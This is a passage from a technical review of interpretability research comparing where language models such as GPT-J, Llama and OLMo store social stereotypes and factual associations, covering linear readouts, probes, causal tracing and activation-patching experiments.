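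They scored each formula in two ways. Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the formula and the full model give the same top answer. Causality tests whether the formula also works backwards. To turn the answer from o (trumpet) into o′ (guitar), the formula implies that s should change by

Δs = W⁻¹ (o′ − o)

The experimenter adds Δs to the state at "Miles Davis" and lets the model continue. The edit succeeds if the model's top answer is now "guitar". (In practice they inverted only the largest components of W, because the small ones add noise.)

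Their dataset has 47 relations, of which 26 are factual, eight commonsense and six linguistic. The other seven are what they call implicit biases, such as the gender of an occupation or the religion that a name suggests. The table shows some of the results for GPT-J, which has 28 layers. The layer listed is the one from which edits worked best.

| Relation | Type | Possible answers | Layer | Faithfulness | Causality |
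|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation and gender | bias | 2 | 4 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Name and birthplace | bias | 8 | 7 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Name and gender | bias | 2 | embedding | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Name and religion | bias | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Characteristic and gender | bias | 2 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Occupation and age | bias | 2 | 5 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Country and largest city | fact | 24 | 10 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
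| Country and capital | fact | 24 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Athlete and sport | fact | 5 | 6 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Landmark and continent | fact | 5 | 4 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Company and headquarters | fact | 163 | 6 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Company and chief executive | fact | 287 | 6 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

The six bias relations with a GPT-J score have an average faithfulness of 0.83, compared with 0.48 for the 26 factual relations. Average causality is 0.98 for bias and 0.72 for facts. (The seventh bias relation, university degree and gender, has no GPT-J score.)

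### Why the averages mislead

On these averages, stereotypes are much easier to read than facts, but four of the six bias relations have only two possible answers, so a formula that guessed between them would often be right. The three factual relations with eight or fewer answers (sports, instruments and continents) average 0.64, which closes nearly half of the gap. However, a relation with many possible answers can still have a good readout, as the capitals show.

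At the other extreme, no linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried exceeded 6% for company chief executives, even though they tested only companies whose chief executive GPT-J had named correctly. They suggest there are too many possible names for the model to encode linearly at a single layer, so it may use a more complicated procedure across several layers. If that is right, facts of this kind are more spread out than the stereotypes are.

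The bias results also rest on very little data. GPT-J gave the expected answer for only 96 of the 213 bias items, compared with 4,652 of the 9,696 factual ones. The dataset has 19 occupations for the gender relation. Each trial used eight of them as examples, and GPT-J gave the expected gender for about ten of the others. The score of 0.98 is an average over 24 such trials, which all used the same 19 occupations.

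The expected answer in a bias relation is the stereotype, so keeping only the items that GPT-J answered as expected excludes every occupation for which it gave a different answer. The experiment also looks only at the top answer. It therefore treats a 55% probability for "woman" the same as a 95% probability, and doesn't measure how strong the association is. Hernandez and colleagues mention the full distribution of answers as a subject for future work.

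### How early the association is readable

To measure what the first layers contribute, Hernandez and colleagues also fitted the formula to the subject's raw embedding. In every category, including bias, this version was less faithful than the one fitted to a later state. The early layers therefore make stereotypes easier to read, just as they do for facts.

Linear readouts work best at a median layer of 4 for the bias relations and 6 for the factual ones. MEMIT edits facts in layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J (4 to 9 counting from 1), so the gender of an occupation is readable before most of those layers have run. For names and gender, edits worked best on the embedding, but the same was true of one factual relation, the years presidents were elected. The two-layer difference is weak evidence that stereotypes are readable earlier than facts, because there are only six bias relations and the best layer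 was chosen by a search for each relation.

An early readout also does not show that the stereotype is stored in the early weights. W summarises everything that the remaining layers do to the state, so it also captures any association that those layers store, provided they apply it almost linearly. For example, the state after layer 4 might represent "nurse" only as a caring job in a hospital, and the later layers might add the association with "woman".

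### What different readouts share

Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, tested whether each relation needs its own readout by applying each relation's formula to the subjects of every other relation. The formulas for the gender of occupations, characteristics and university degrees were almost interchangeable, with a faithfulness of about 0.65 in any combination. Christ and colleagues concluded that such a formula extracts a general property, such as gender or country, rather than one particular relation. The 47 matrices were also highly redundant. They have about 788 million parameters in total, but a jointly trained network with under a million reproduced the answers better.

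Christ and colleagues then added relations about the gender of authors, scientists, athletes, actors and fictional characters. They expected all the gender relations to form one group, but found two. Formulas for occupations, characteristics and degrees worked on one another's relations, as did formulas for named individuals, but the two groups stayed separate.

This is close to the comparison between "nurse" and Marie Curie needed for the earlier argument about rank. Both groups have the same possible answers, "woman" and "man", so the number of answers can't explain the split. The split suggests that GPT-J represents the gender of a known person differently from the gender it associates with a role, at least at the last subject token.

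This could have less interesting explanations, though. People's names usually have several tokens, while roles often have one. A constant b that suits occupations could also push every name towards the same answer, even if W maps names and occupations in the same way. Each relation has only 19 to 38 examples.

Rohweder and colleagues used OLMo 3 7B to study why some relations are more linear than others. They built a readout that contains no information about the relation. It takes the answer the model would give if asked about, say, the person's sport, and measures how highly that answer ranks in the subject's state under the neutral prompt "[name] is known for". Across 28 relations, this score had a correlation of 0.74 with the faithfulness of the fitted formulas. The formulas seem to work when the answer is already prominent in the subject's state, before the prompt specifies the relation.

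They left out occupations because the neutral prompt makes sense only for named subjects, so the result covers just three of the bias relations. In OLMo, the birthplace and the religion that a name suggests both scored 0.97. The gender that a name suggests scored only 0.53, on fewer than ten test items, compared with 0.80 in GPT-J. Company executives again scored lowest, at 0.05.

The analysis also supports the suspicion that the number of possible answers affects the score. Relations in which many subjects share an answer tended to be more faithful than the neutral readout predicted, and relations in which almost every answer is unique tended to be less faithful. A high score for a stereotype may therefore reflect only the small number of possible answers.

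### Probes at every layer

Probes can cover more kinds of stereotype than these relations do. *Fairness Mediator* found stereotype associations mainly in the middle and deeper MLP layers. It generated 1,000 prompts for each attribute, such as "The violence was carried out by a", and recorded every MLP layer's output at the last token. A small neural network for each layer then learned to predict from that output the probabilities that the language model gave to different groups.

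The choice of token and label affects where the scores peak. The probe predicts the model's own next word, so layers nearer the output have an advantage regardless of where the association arises. A probe at the word "violence" might have found the association in much earlier layers.

Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, compared where in a model a probe works best with where the internal states most affect the answer. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B with questions in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish about six kinds of stereotype, such as age and disability. In one question, a grandfather and grandson are trying to book a cab by phone, and the grandson is struggling with the app. The model has to say who was uncomfortable with the phone. The correct answer is "grandson", and the stereotyped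 answer is "grandfather".

The probe was a linear classifier trained to tell whether the correct or the stereotyped answer had been appended to a text, using hidden states averaged over all tokens. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, its score peaked at 0.85 in Llama (layer 15 of 32) and at around 0.90 in Qwen and Gemma (layers 21 to 23). Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at chance.

To estimate influence they used attribution patching, a fast approximation of activation patching. It takes the difference between a state in a clean run and in a corrupted run, and multiplies it by the gradient of the answer:

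attribution(l) ≈ ∇m · (clean state − corrupted state)

Here m is the gap in logits between the correct answer and the highest-scoring alternative, and the gradient measures how sensitive m is to the state at layer l. In all three models, attribution was highest at the final layer. The probe peaked earlier, by 53% of the model's depth in Llama, 48% in Gemma and 36% in Qwen.

Attribution first became detectable at layer 11 in Llama and layer 17 in the other two models, in each case before the probe reached its peak. The experiment therefore does not show that models represent a stereotype in the middle layers and use it only in the final ones. Tumurchuluun and colleagues stress that they compare peaks, not first appearances.

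A late peak is also partly an expected result of the method. The final residual stream contains everything the output depends on, and the approximation is most accurate there because little computation remains.

The probe also has a weakness, because the stereotyped answer contradicts the text in every training example. A classifier could therefore succeed by detecting the contradiction without detecting the stereotype.

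### Why readable information may go unused

Even a perfect probe could find a stereotype in a layer that doesn't use it. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a gender leaning in the embedding of "nurse" stays there until some component removes it. A probe can read it at layers 10 and 20 even if no head or MLP between them responds to it. For the leaning to affect a pronoun several words later, an attention head has to copy it to the last token, and later weights have to turn it into a higher logit for "she". A probe can detect the leaning without these steps because it is trained to find the right direction.

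A probe may also rely on features that the model uses for something else. Gonen and Goldberg's classifier could still predict gender after the gender direction had been removed, presumably because it learned which kinds of word tend to be associated with men and which with women. A model might use the same features to distinguish hospital jobs from building trades, but not to choose a pronoun.

Hernandez and colleagues found that a model's internal state can contain a fact that the model doesn't use in its answer. They gave GPT-J prompts that state a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then asked it to complete the sentence a third time. Across 11,891 prompts, the model's top answer was correct only 2% of the time. But when they applied the linear formula for the relation to the state at the last mention of the subject, the top answer was correct 54% of the time.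 The state at "England" often still contained "London" even though the output followed the repeated text.

Removing a feature associated with stereotyped answers does not always reduce a model's bias. Tumurchuluun and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many separate features, and selected the features that best distinguished stereotyped answers from alternatives. They then switched off 535 of these in Llama, one at a time, and measured bias on a second benchmark. On average, bias fell slightly, but for disability it moved towards the stereotype. A feature's layer depth explained almost none of the variation in whether removing it raised or lowered bias.

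## Evidence from causal tracing of stereotypes

Causal tracing tests whether an internal state affects a model's output, which readouts do not. Researchers used it to locate facts in GPT-2 XL, and several teams have since applied it to stereotypes about gender, race and occupation. Most found the largest effects in early layers, at the word for the person or group. Facts are usually located in later layers, but differences between the experiments could explain much of the gap.

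Since a stereotype has no correct answer, experimenters trace another measure, such as the gap in probability between "he" and "she". They also have to decide which words to corrupt. In "The nurse is crying because", either "nurse" or "crying" might suggest a woman.

### Occupations in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Locating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, stayed closest to the original method. They traced 1,000 sentences about people in various occupations through GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Their measure of bias was

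bias = |P(he) − P(she)|

They used the same three runs as for facts, but added noise to every token of the sentence, not only the subject. The noise lowered the measure by 0.229 on average in GPT-2 XL and 0.354 in GPT-J. They then restored whole states one at a time, and MLP or attention outputs in groups of ten neighbouring layers.

Restoration had the largest effects in the MLPs of the bottom layers at the last token of the occupation, and in the attention of the top layers at the last token of the prompt. Both effects were clearer in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, some MLPs near the top also contributed, for example at layer 35 of 48.

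Cai and colleagues also repeated the test that freezes MLP outputs at their corrupted values. States in the bottom layers then lost their effect, while states near the top kept most of theirs. The stereotype therefore seems to depend on MLP computation after the model has read the occupation.

This closely resembles the account of fact recall, except that Cai and colleagues write "bottom" where Meng and colleagues wrote "middle". The difference is smaller than those words suggest, since the peak for facts in GPT-2 XL was a little under a third of the way up the network. Cai and colleagues later edited the "bottom" layers of GPT-J, choosing layers 3 to 8, the same layers in which MEMIT edits facts. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduced MEMIT, had already traced facts in GPT-J and found the same pair of sites, with MLPs at the last subject token and attention at the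 last token. Tracing in GPT-J therefore gives little reason to think that facts and occupational stereotypes are in different layers.

### Groups and traits in whole sentences

*BiasEdit* traced a broader kind of stereotype using StereoSet, a benchmark of paired sentences such as the stereotyped "Girls tend to be more soft than boys" and its opposite, "Girls tend to be more determined than boys". The experiment used 500 samples and GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers. It added noise only to the words for the group, such as "girls", and measured the absolute difference between the log probabilities of the two sentences.

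At those words, MLPs had much larger effects than attention in layers 0 to 5 for gender and layers 0 to 10 for race. In the upper layers, the token just before the trait also had a large effect, which is unsurprising because the model predicts the trait there.

Two of the researchers behind *BiasEdit* later joined Yahia and colleagues, who repeated the experiment on four newer models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the absolute difference with a signed one, so that a preference for the stereotype counted as positive and a preference against it as negative. They reported the share of the lost preference that each restoration brought back:

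NIE = (restored − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

The table gives the results for gender at the group word, where 1 means full recovery and 0 means none. The "Whole state" column shows recovery from restoring the residual stream after the first layer (layer 0). The other columns show recovery from restoring only the MLP or attention outputs of the first three or four layers.

| Model | Whole state | MLP outputs | Attention outputs |
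|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.09 |

The effect of restoring the whole state was already close to its maximum at layer 0 in every model, but the components responsible differed. MLPs accounted for most of this effect in Llama and Pythia. In Qwen, either MLPs or attention alone could restore most of the preference, while in OLMo neither could. Choe and colleagues had similarly found that early attention had an unusually large effect on facts in Qwen models. This agreement suggests that the traces partly reflect how a model family processes any subject, whether the prompt concerns a fact or a stereotype.

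The noise also removed only part of the preference, and a trace can locate only the part that the noise removes. In OLMo, the signed gender difference was 0.241 before the noise, which lowered it by 0.096, or 40%. Across the four base models and three types of bias, the reduction ranged from 29% to 85%. Some of the remaining preference may have nothing to do with the group. If "lazy" is a more common word than "diligent", a model may prefer it after almost any subject.

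### Swapping one profession for another

Prakash and Lee (2024), in *Interpreting Bias in Large Language Models*, swapped activations between prompts instead of adding noise. They put 55 professions into 15 templates such as "The doctor said that". If the model associated a profession with men, they replaced the MLP outputs at the profession token with those for "nanny" in the same template. If the model associated it with women, they used the outputs for "wrestler". They then checked whether the model's ranking of "he" and "she" reversed.

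Replacing the outputs of MLP layers 1 to 5 reversed the ranking in 75% of samples in Llama 3 8B, 73% in Mistral 7B, and fewer in Llama 2 7B. Some of the failures involved professions that the model splits into several tokens, such as "entrepreneur", which becomes three. When Prakash and Lee swapped all the tokens with those of a profession that has the same number of tokens, such as "librarian", the ranking reversed in these cases too.

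However, the swap may replace the whole profession and not just its gender. To check this, Prakash and Lee let each model continue 20 successfully reversed samples. The continuation was still clearly related to the original profession in 75% of cases for Llama 2 and 55% for Mistral, but only 40% for Llama 3. After "The officer said that", for instance, the altered Llama 3 wrote about a woman who was not a suspect in a "true crime case". If early MLP outputs identify the word "doctor", replacing them with those for "nanny" is much like changing the word in the prompt. That would change the pronoun no matter where the model stores the stereotype.

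*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) traced how an assigned identity affects a model's answers. Swapping the first MLP layer's output at the identity token had nearly the same effect as swapping it at every token of the prompt. MLP layers 1 to 3 and attention layers 9 to 11 had the largest effects overall.

Prakash and Lee also tried a stereotype that does not involve a profession. Llama 3 continues "Washing the dishes is the duty of the" with words such as "wife" and "maid". When they replaced the layer 1 MLP output at "dishes" with the one for "road", the likely continuations changed to "residents" and "municipality". When they used the output for "car" instead, "man" became likely. This is a single prompt, and again the swap may have changed the object being washed. Still, it shows that the relevant early site can be at a word for a thing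 as well as a word for a person.

The components that moved gender information to the last token were more scattered. Prakash and Lee estimated which attention heads contributed most and patched as many as 100 of them, but the pronoun ranking did not reverse. They then patched the full attention output of every layer that contained a high-scoring head, an average of 15 layers in Llama 3 and 18 each in Llama 2 and Mistral. This reversed the ranking in 80% of samples for Llama 3, about 70% for Llama 2 and fewer than half for Mistral. So even if the gender association arises in a few early MLPs, many layers help move it to the last token.

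Patching the MLPs from layer 21 upwards at the last token left the ranking unchanged in 93% of samples for Llama 3, 97% for Mistral and 100% for Llama 2. The few reversals mostly involved stereotypically male jobs followed by "cried because" and stereotypically female jobs followed by "yelled because". Prakash and Lee suspect that these upper MLPs associate the verbs with a gender. An experiment that corrupts only the occupation would miss that contribution.

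### Writing a patient's gender and race

The clearest exception to the early-layer pattern comes from Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*. They asked OLMo-7B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, to write clinical vignettes, short descriptions of invented patients with a given condition. In the model's vignettes, 98% of sarcoidosis patients and 94% of multiple sclerosis patients were women, well above the real shares.

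Ahsan and colleagues did not corrupt the name of the condition. Instead, they ran the sentence "The patient is Male", saved the MLP output at the word "Male", and inserted it at one token of the vignette prompt in the same layer. They tried this for every layer and token and calculated a rewrite score:

rewrite score = (P*(Male) − P(Male)) / (1 − P(Male))

P and P* are the probabilities of "Male" before and after the insertion. A score of 1 means the insertion raised this probability to 1. The average score over six conditions was highest at layer 18, at the last token of the condition's name. For rheumatoid arthritis and sarcoidosis, the score was higher at an earlier token, perhaps because the first part of the name was enough to identify the disease.

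They then generated 1,000 vignettes per condition with the layer 18 output inserted. At its normal strength, the insertion did not change the patients' gender for sarcoidosis or multiple sclerosis. When they multiplied the inserted output by 2 or more, every patient became male. The text remained about as fluent as before, measured by how well a second model could predict it.

An output taken from "prostate" in a prompt about prostate cancer also made every patient male once scaled up, so the gender signal did not have to come from the word "Male". To make patients female instead, Ahsan and colleagues inserted the output for "preeclampsia", a complication of pregnancy, into prompts about colon cancer. The share of female patients rose from 8% to 96% without scaling, and to 100% when they doubled the output.

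The prostate signal also worked outside medicine. Ahsan and colleagues collected 46 sentences in which OLMo used female pronouns for people in jobs such as nurse or secretary. They used 20 of them to choose a scaling factor of 5 for the signal. At that scale, the signal changed the pronoun in 25 of the other 26. This fits the idea of a shared gender direction, since the same vector affected the gender assigned to both patients and workers.

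Race was harder to change. Insertions had the most effect in layer 4 and layers 18 to 20, but changing a single layer did less than it had for gender, even with scaling. Changing neighbouring layers together worked better, and the best window covered a central layer and the five on each side, about a third of the network. Ahsan and colleagues conclude that gender is highly localised and race somewhat more dispersed. This comparison has the weakness discussed earlier, because the gender experiment had two possible answers and the race experiment had at least four.

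These experiments show where an experimenter can write a gender into the model, but the model may store the link between a disease and a gender somewhere else. Suppose an MLP in layer 3 adds the association between multiple sclerosis and women, and the residual stream carries it to later layers. A strong "male" signal inserted at layer 18 could still override it if later attention heads read the result.

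The failure at normal strength supports this possibility. Inserting the output for "Male" also removes whatever the layer 18 MLP would have added at that token. If that output had been the only source of the association, removing it should have greatly reduced the share of women, even without scaling. Having to double the signal suggests that a female signal from other layers or tokens remained. The unscaled result for preeclampsia is better evidence that layer 18 carries a gender implied by a disease. But preeclampsia occurs only in pregnancy, so its link to women is more like the gender in the definition of "king" than the stereotype attached to "nurse".

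Information written this way influences the model's other predictions. Ahsan and colleagues removed gendered words from 1,000 hospital notes about patients with anxiety and assigned a gender by patching the residual stream at the last token. OLMo predicted a risk of depression 3.5 percentage points more often with a female patch than with a male one. In a similar experiment with race, the difference between Black and white patients was 8.25 points.

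### Tracing in 2026

More recent studies mostly find the same early-layer result, although they use open models from 2025 or earlier. Yahia and colleagues compared three base models with versions trained to follow instructions and found that this training hardly changed where the stereotypes they studied had their effect. The curves across layers were very similar. When they restored clean states from one version in the other, the recovered share at layer 0 differed by at most 0.024 from the share recovered with the model's own states.

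In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a stereotype conflicts with the text. One of their prompts introduces a technician as "they" and then mentions a customer who is "she". The model must then supply a pronoun for the technician. It could repeat "they", copy the more recent "she", or fall back on the stereotype and write "he".

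Instead of replacing a whole state, they trained an algorithm to find a set of directions within a layer that could be swapped between prompts to produce the pronoun each explanation predicts. The stereotype directions worked best at layer 8 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, layer 7 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B and layer 10 of 40 in OLMo 2 13B. All three are a quarter of the way up. There, the swaps produced the stereotyped pronoun in 74% to 84% of cases. (For the other three models in this experiment the paper gives conflicting layers, such as 0, 6 and 14 for OLMo 2 7B.)

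However, these directions overlapped heavily with the ones that link a technician to the pronoun stated in the text, and Trinley and colleagues could not clearly separate the two. The directions for copying the latest pronoun were distinct from both. The site may therefore be where a model links a pronoun to an occupation for any reason, including when the text states the link.

*It's How You Ask* (2026) offers weaker evidence for an early site. It used patching to measure the effects of gender-associated phrasing across 1,034 pairs of prompts in a 28-layer model. Patching layers 0 to 7 changed the model's output most, with a KL divergence (a measure of how far two probability distributions differ) of 6.4 to 6.6. But the divergence was still 5.4 at layer 22, so the effect is better described as broad than as local. KL divergence also counts every change in the output, whether or not it relates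 to bias.

### The sites side by side

The table gives each site's position as a share of the model's depth, with the site for facts in the first row. Some studies count layers from 0 and others may count from 1, so a difference of one layer means little.

| Study | Model | Association | Main early or middle site | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | facts about named subjects | state at layer 15 of 48 | 31% |
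| Cai and colleagues | GPT-J | occupation and gender | MLP layers 3–8 of 28 (as chosen for editing) | 11–29% |
| *BiasEdit* | GPT-2 medium | gender and traits | MLP layers 0–5 of 24 | 0–21% |
| *BiasEdit* | GPT-2 medium | race and traits | MLP layers 0–10 of 24 | 0–42% |
| Prakash and Lee | Llama 3 8B | occupation and gender | MLP layers 1–5 of 32 | 3–16% |
| Yahia and colleagues | four small models | gender, race and profession | state at layer 0 of 16 or 28 | 0% |
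| Trinley and colleagues | Llama, Qwen and OLMo | occupation and pronoun | directions at layers 7–10 of 28–40 | 25% |
| Ahsan and colleagues | OLMo-7B | disease and gender | MLP layer 18 of 32 | 56% |
| Ahsan and colleagues | OLMo-7B | disease and race | MLP layers 4 and 18–20 of 32 | 13% and 56–63% |

Most stereotype sites are in the lowest third of the network, and the site for facts is near the top of that range. This is evidence against the idea that a stereotype's effect builds up evenly over all layers. It is weaker evidence about whether stereotypes and facts share a store, because the studies did not trace the same kinds of words in the same way.

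### Why the studies disagree

The length of the subject may explain much of the gap between facts and stereotypes. "Nurse" is usually one token, while "The Space Needle" is four in an example from Hase and colleagues. If the noise affects only one token, restoring that token's state after the first layer lets the rest of the network compute almost everything as normal, so the effect is large from the first layer.

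Restoring one early state in a four-token name leaves noise in the other three tokens. The effect becomes large only after the model combines the tokens into one representation, which takes several layers. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* suggests that the strong effect of early attention in GPT-J comes from this step. The effect would therefore peak earlier for a one-token occupation than for a long name, even if the same MLPs stored both associations. The late site for diseases, many of which also have long names, fits this explanation, though Ahsan and colleagues used a different intervention.

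The choice of noise also affects the results for the top layers. If the experimenter corrupts only the subject, the model can still predict that a pronoun should follow "because". Cai and colleagues corrupted every word, so their model may have lost this information too. Suppose that P(she) falls from 0.35 to 0.035 and P(he) from 0.05 to 0.005. The gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.03, even though "she" is still seven times as likely as "he". Restoring a state at the last token could then widen the gap simply by making pronouns likely again, so some of the effect in the top layers may reflect grammar.

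Absolute differences also hide the direction of a bias. If noise changes P(she) from 0.35 to 0.05 and P(he) from 0.05 to 0.20, the preference reverses, but the absolute gap only falls from 0.30 to 0.15, as if half the bias had survived. A restored state that pushed the model further towards "he" would then count as restoring the bias. Cai and colleagues and *BiasEdit* both used absolute differences. Yahia and colleagues still found an early effect with a signed measure, so this problem can't be the main reason for the early sites.

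Wide windows make it harder to tell which layers matter. In GPT-J, the ten-layer window that Cai and colleagues centred on layer 5 runs from layer 1 to layer 10, more than a third of the network. A peak there could come from one important layer or from ten that each contribute a little. Prakash and Lee also needed several MLP layers together to reverse most of their samples, so their models seem unlikely to store stereotypes in a single layer.

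Averaging can also hide variation between prompts. Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing effects peak in very different layers for different facts, and the same may be true of stereotypes. A smooth curve averaged over 1,000 sentences could come from one shared mechanism or from many narrow ones in different places.

### What a trace can reveal about storage

Consider three imaginary networks that all predict "she" after a sentence about a nurse:

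- Network A stores the gender association in the embedding of "nurse".
- Network B stores it in an early MLP.
- Network C has an early MLP that only identifies the word, and a middle MLP that looks up its gender.

Noise on "nurse" removes the preference in all three networks, and restoring the state after the first layer brings it back in all three, so the large effects at layer 0 can't distinguish between the networks. Restoring only the early MLP's output would do little in Network A but could bring the preference back in B and C. The early MLP sites in GPT-2 medium, Llama and Pythia are thus compatible with a stereotype stored early or in the middle layers, where models are thought to look up facts.

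To separate these cases, an experimenter can restore a state from just above the early MLP and freeze every MLP after it. The preference should then return in Networks A and B but not in C. Cai and colleagues' version of this test favours C, because states in the bottom layers lost their effect without the MLPs. However, they do not report the exact layer where this dependence ends. The frozen MLPs also keep adding their responses to a noisy word, which could cancel a preference that the restored state already contained.

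Even a precise trace identifies only activations, and the best weights to edit may be in other layers, as Hase and colleagues showed for facts. If the traced site is disabled, other sites may also take over and produce the stereotype.

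## Experiments that compare fact recall and stereotyped guesses directly

Most tracing studies cover only facts or only stereotypes, so differences between their results could come from the prompts, the noise or the model. Three groups of researchers have each tested both kinds of association with one method in one model. In the most detailed of these experiments, recalled facts depended on middle MLP layers at the last subject token, but guesses based on a name or on the wording of the prompt did not. However, the facts were about well-known subjects and the guesses were about people and things that don't exist, so the difference may have more to do with familiarity than with stereotypes.

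### Right answers from guesswork

A language model can complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has learned where she was born, or only because it associates Swedish-sounding names with Sweden, which is a statistical stereotype. The output is the same in both cases, so researchers can't distinguish recall from guessing by counting correct answers.

*E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) showed that BERT can guess a person's native language from how their name sounds. BERT correctly answered French for the actor Jean Marais, but answered Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. It also chose Albanian for Orane Demazis and English for Annick Alane, both French-speaking actors.

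To measure the effect, they removed questions with revealing names from LAMA, a benchmark of factual statements with a missing word. One filter deleted the 12% of questions whose answer is part of the subject's name, such as "Apple" for the maker of the Apple Watch. For questions about people, they also asked BERT in which language, city or country each part of the person's name is common, and deleted the question if the correct answer was among BERT's top three guesses. This second filter removed 58% of the questions about native languages.

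The smaller version of BERT answered 29.2% of the original questions correctly, 22.3% after the first deletion and 20.2% after both. Most of the fall came from removing questions that contained their own answer, and only about two points came from the filter for people's names. But that filter applied to only seven relations and the score is an average over all relations, so the fall within those seven must have been larger. When Poerner and colleagues replaced each name with a vector that identified the subject without spelling the name, the score fell by less than one point. *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) reports that several models with extra factual training also did worse on the filtered questions.

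### Sorting recalled facts from guesses

Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, looked for this difference inside the network. Their method, called PRISM, builds a separate set of prompts for each model, because one model may have memorised what another has to guess. They applied it to GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B. The prompts covered seven relations, such as place of birth, citizenship and capital city, with at least five paraphrases of each. Three questions determined how they sorted a prediction:

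- Does it complete a fact? The prompt has to ask for one, and the prediction has to be of the right type, such as a place for a birthplace.
- Is the model confident? The same answer has to appear among its top three predictions for at least five paraphrases.
- Could the model have used a heuristic, meaning a shortcut based on surface cues, instead of memory?

Three filters check for such shortcuts. The lexical filter checks whether the answer overlaps with the subject's name. The name filter prompts the model for the city or country where the name is common, and the prompt filter replaces the subject with a word like "she" or "it". The last two filters flag a prediction if it also appears among the model's top ten answers to these new prompts. Saynova and colleagues used the number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page to estimate whether a model could have memorised a fact.

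For the heuristic cases, the researchers invented the subjects so the model could not have memorised facts about them. They generated 1,000 fantasy names and 200 names each in German, Korean, Russian, French and Japanese styles, along with invented towns, bands, companies and publications, and checked that none matched an entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts. As with the nurse, these cases have no correct answer. GPT-2 XL made "Hirashima Hideyoshi" a citizen of Japan and "Balo Windhair" a citizen of Canada. The name filter accounts for the first answer and the prompt filter for the second.

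The examples of exact recall included only confident, correct predictions about real subjects with many page views, with no detected shortcut. GPT-2 XL had 1,322 predictions that met these strict conditions, but they came from just 191 different facts.

Even so, some guesses may have been counted as recall. GPT-2 XL made 1,771 confident predictions about invented subjects that none of the filters accounted for, such as linking "Nina Schopenhauer" to philosophy. The model can't have memorised those answers, so the filters must have missed the cues it used. One published example of exact recall is that Thomas Ong is a citizen of Singapore, but Ong is a common surname there, so the model may have guessed the answer from his name.

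### Different routes through the network

Saynova and colleagues traced 1,000 predictions of each kind in GPT-2 XL. They divided each effect by the probability lost to the noise, so that high-probability predictions would not dominate the average. They also repeated Geva and colleagues' attention test, which stops the last token from attending to chosen words across a band of layers. The table shows the results for GPT-2 XL. "Guesswork" means an unconfident answer about an obscure real subject, and "ordinary text" means a sentence that doesn't ask for a fact.

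| Kind of prediction | Most important site in tracing | Probability lost without the subject | Probability lost without the other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | middle MLPs, last subject token | 80% | 15–45% |
| Heuristic | no clear peak | almost none | 20% |
| Guesswork | late layers, last token | 40% | 50% |
| Ordinary text | late layers, last token | 7% | 50% |

Only exact recall showed a clear peak in the middle MLP layers. For heuristic answers, states at the last subject token mattered more than they did for ordinary text, which suggests that the model still used some memorised information there. Tracing in both Llama 2 models supported the same conclusions.

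Saynova and colleagues also checked where the answer first appears at the last token. They converted the output of each attention and MLP layer into scores for words and counted how often the top word was the model's prediction. For heuristic answers, the prediction appeared mainly in the outputs of late MLP layers. They infer that a model can retrieve little at an invented name, so it produces the answer at the end of the prompt, using the last token and some information from earlier words.

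These patterns are averages, and individual predictions of different kinds overlap. A small neural network given only the traces sorted predictions into the four kinds with 73% to 78% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance. But for GPT-2 XL, it misclassified 52 of 250 exact recalls as heuristics.

### The classic pattern in a mixture

Saynova and colleagues then pooled 330 exact recalls, 340 heuristic answers and 330 guesses. The average again peaked in the middle MLP layers at the last subject token, even though two thirds of the predictions came from groups that had no such peak when analyzed separately. Someone who saw only this average could conclude that the model had recalled all 1,000 answers in those layers.

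GPT-2 XL's correct answers on CounterFact, the source of the facts that Meng and colleagues traced, may also mix recalled facts with guesses. The model completes 1,209 of the dataset's statements correctly, and the filters flagged 510 of these as possible heuristics. Prompt bias alone could explain 335, name bias alone could explain 155, and both applied to the other 20. Some prompts nearly give away the answer, such as one that ends in "plays the sport of ice". Saynova and colleagues do not treat this as proof that the original results came from a mixture. The model may have known a flagged fact even though a shortcut was available.

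Most of the 510 statements also have nothing to do with social groups. Only 175 involve a person's name, about 14% of the 1,209 statements. However, the name filter could check only 205 statements, so it flagged 85% of those. (The paper reports 92.5%, which doesn't match its counts.) For people, the true answer is usually also the one their name suggests, so CounterFact is a poor dataset for separating facts from name stereotypes.

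These results do not weaken the standard account of fact recall. The peak in the middle MLP layers was clearest in the cases most likely to be real recall, and blocking attention to the subject had a larger effect on those cases than in the original experiment (80% compared with 60%).

### Name bias and prompt bias

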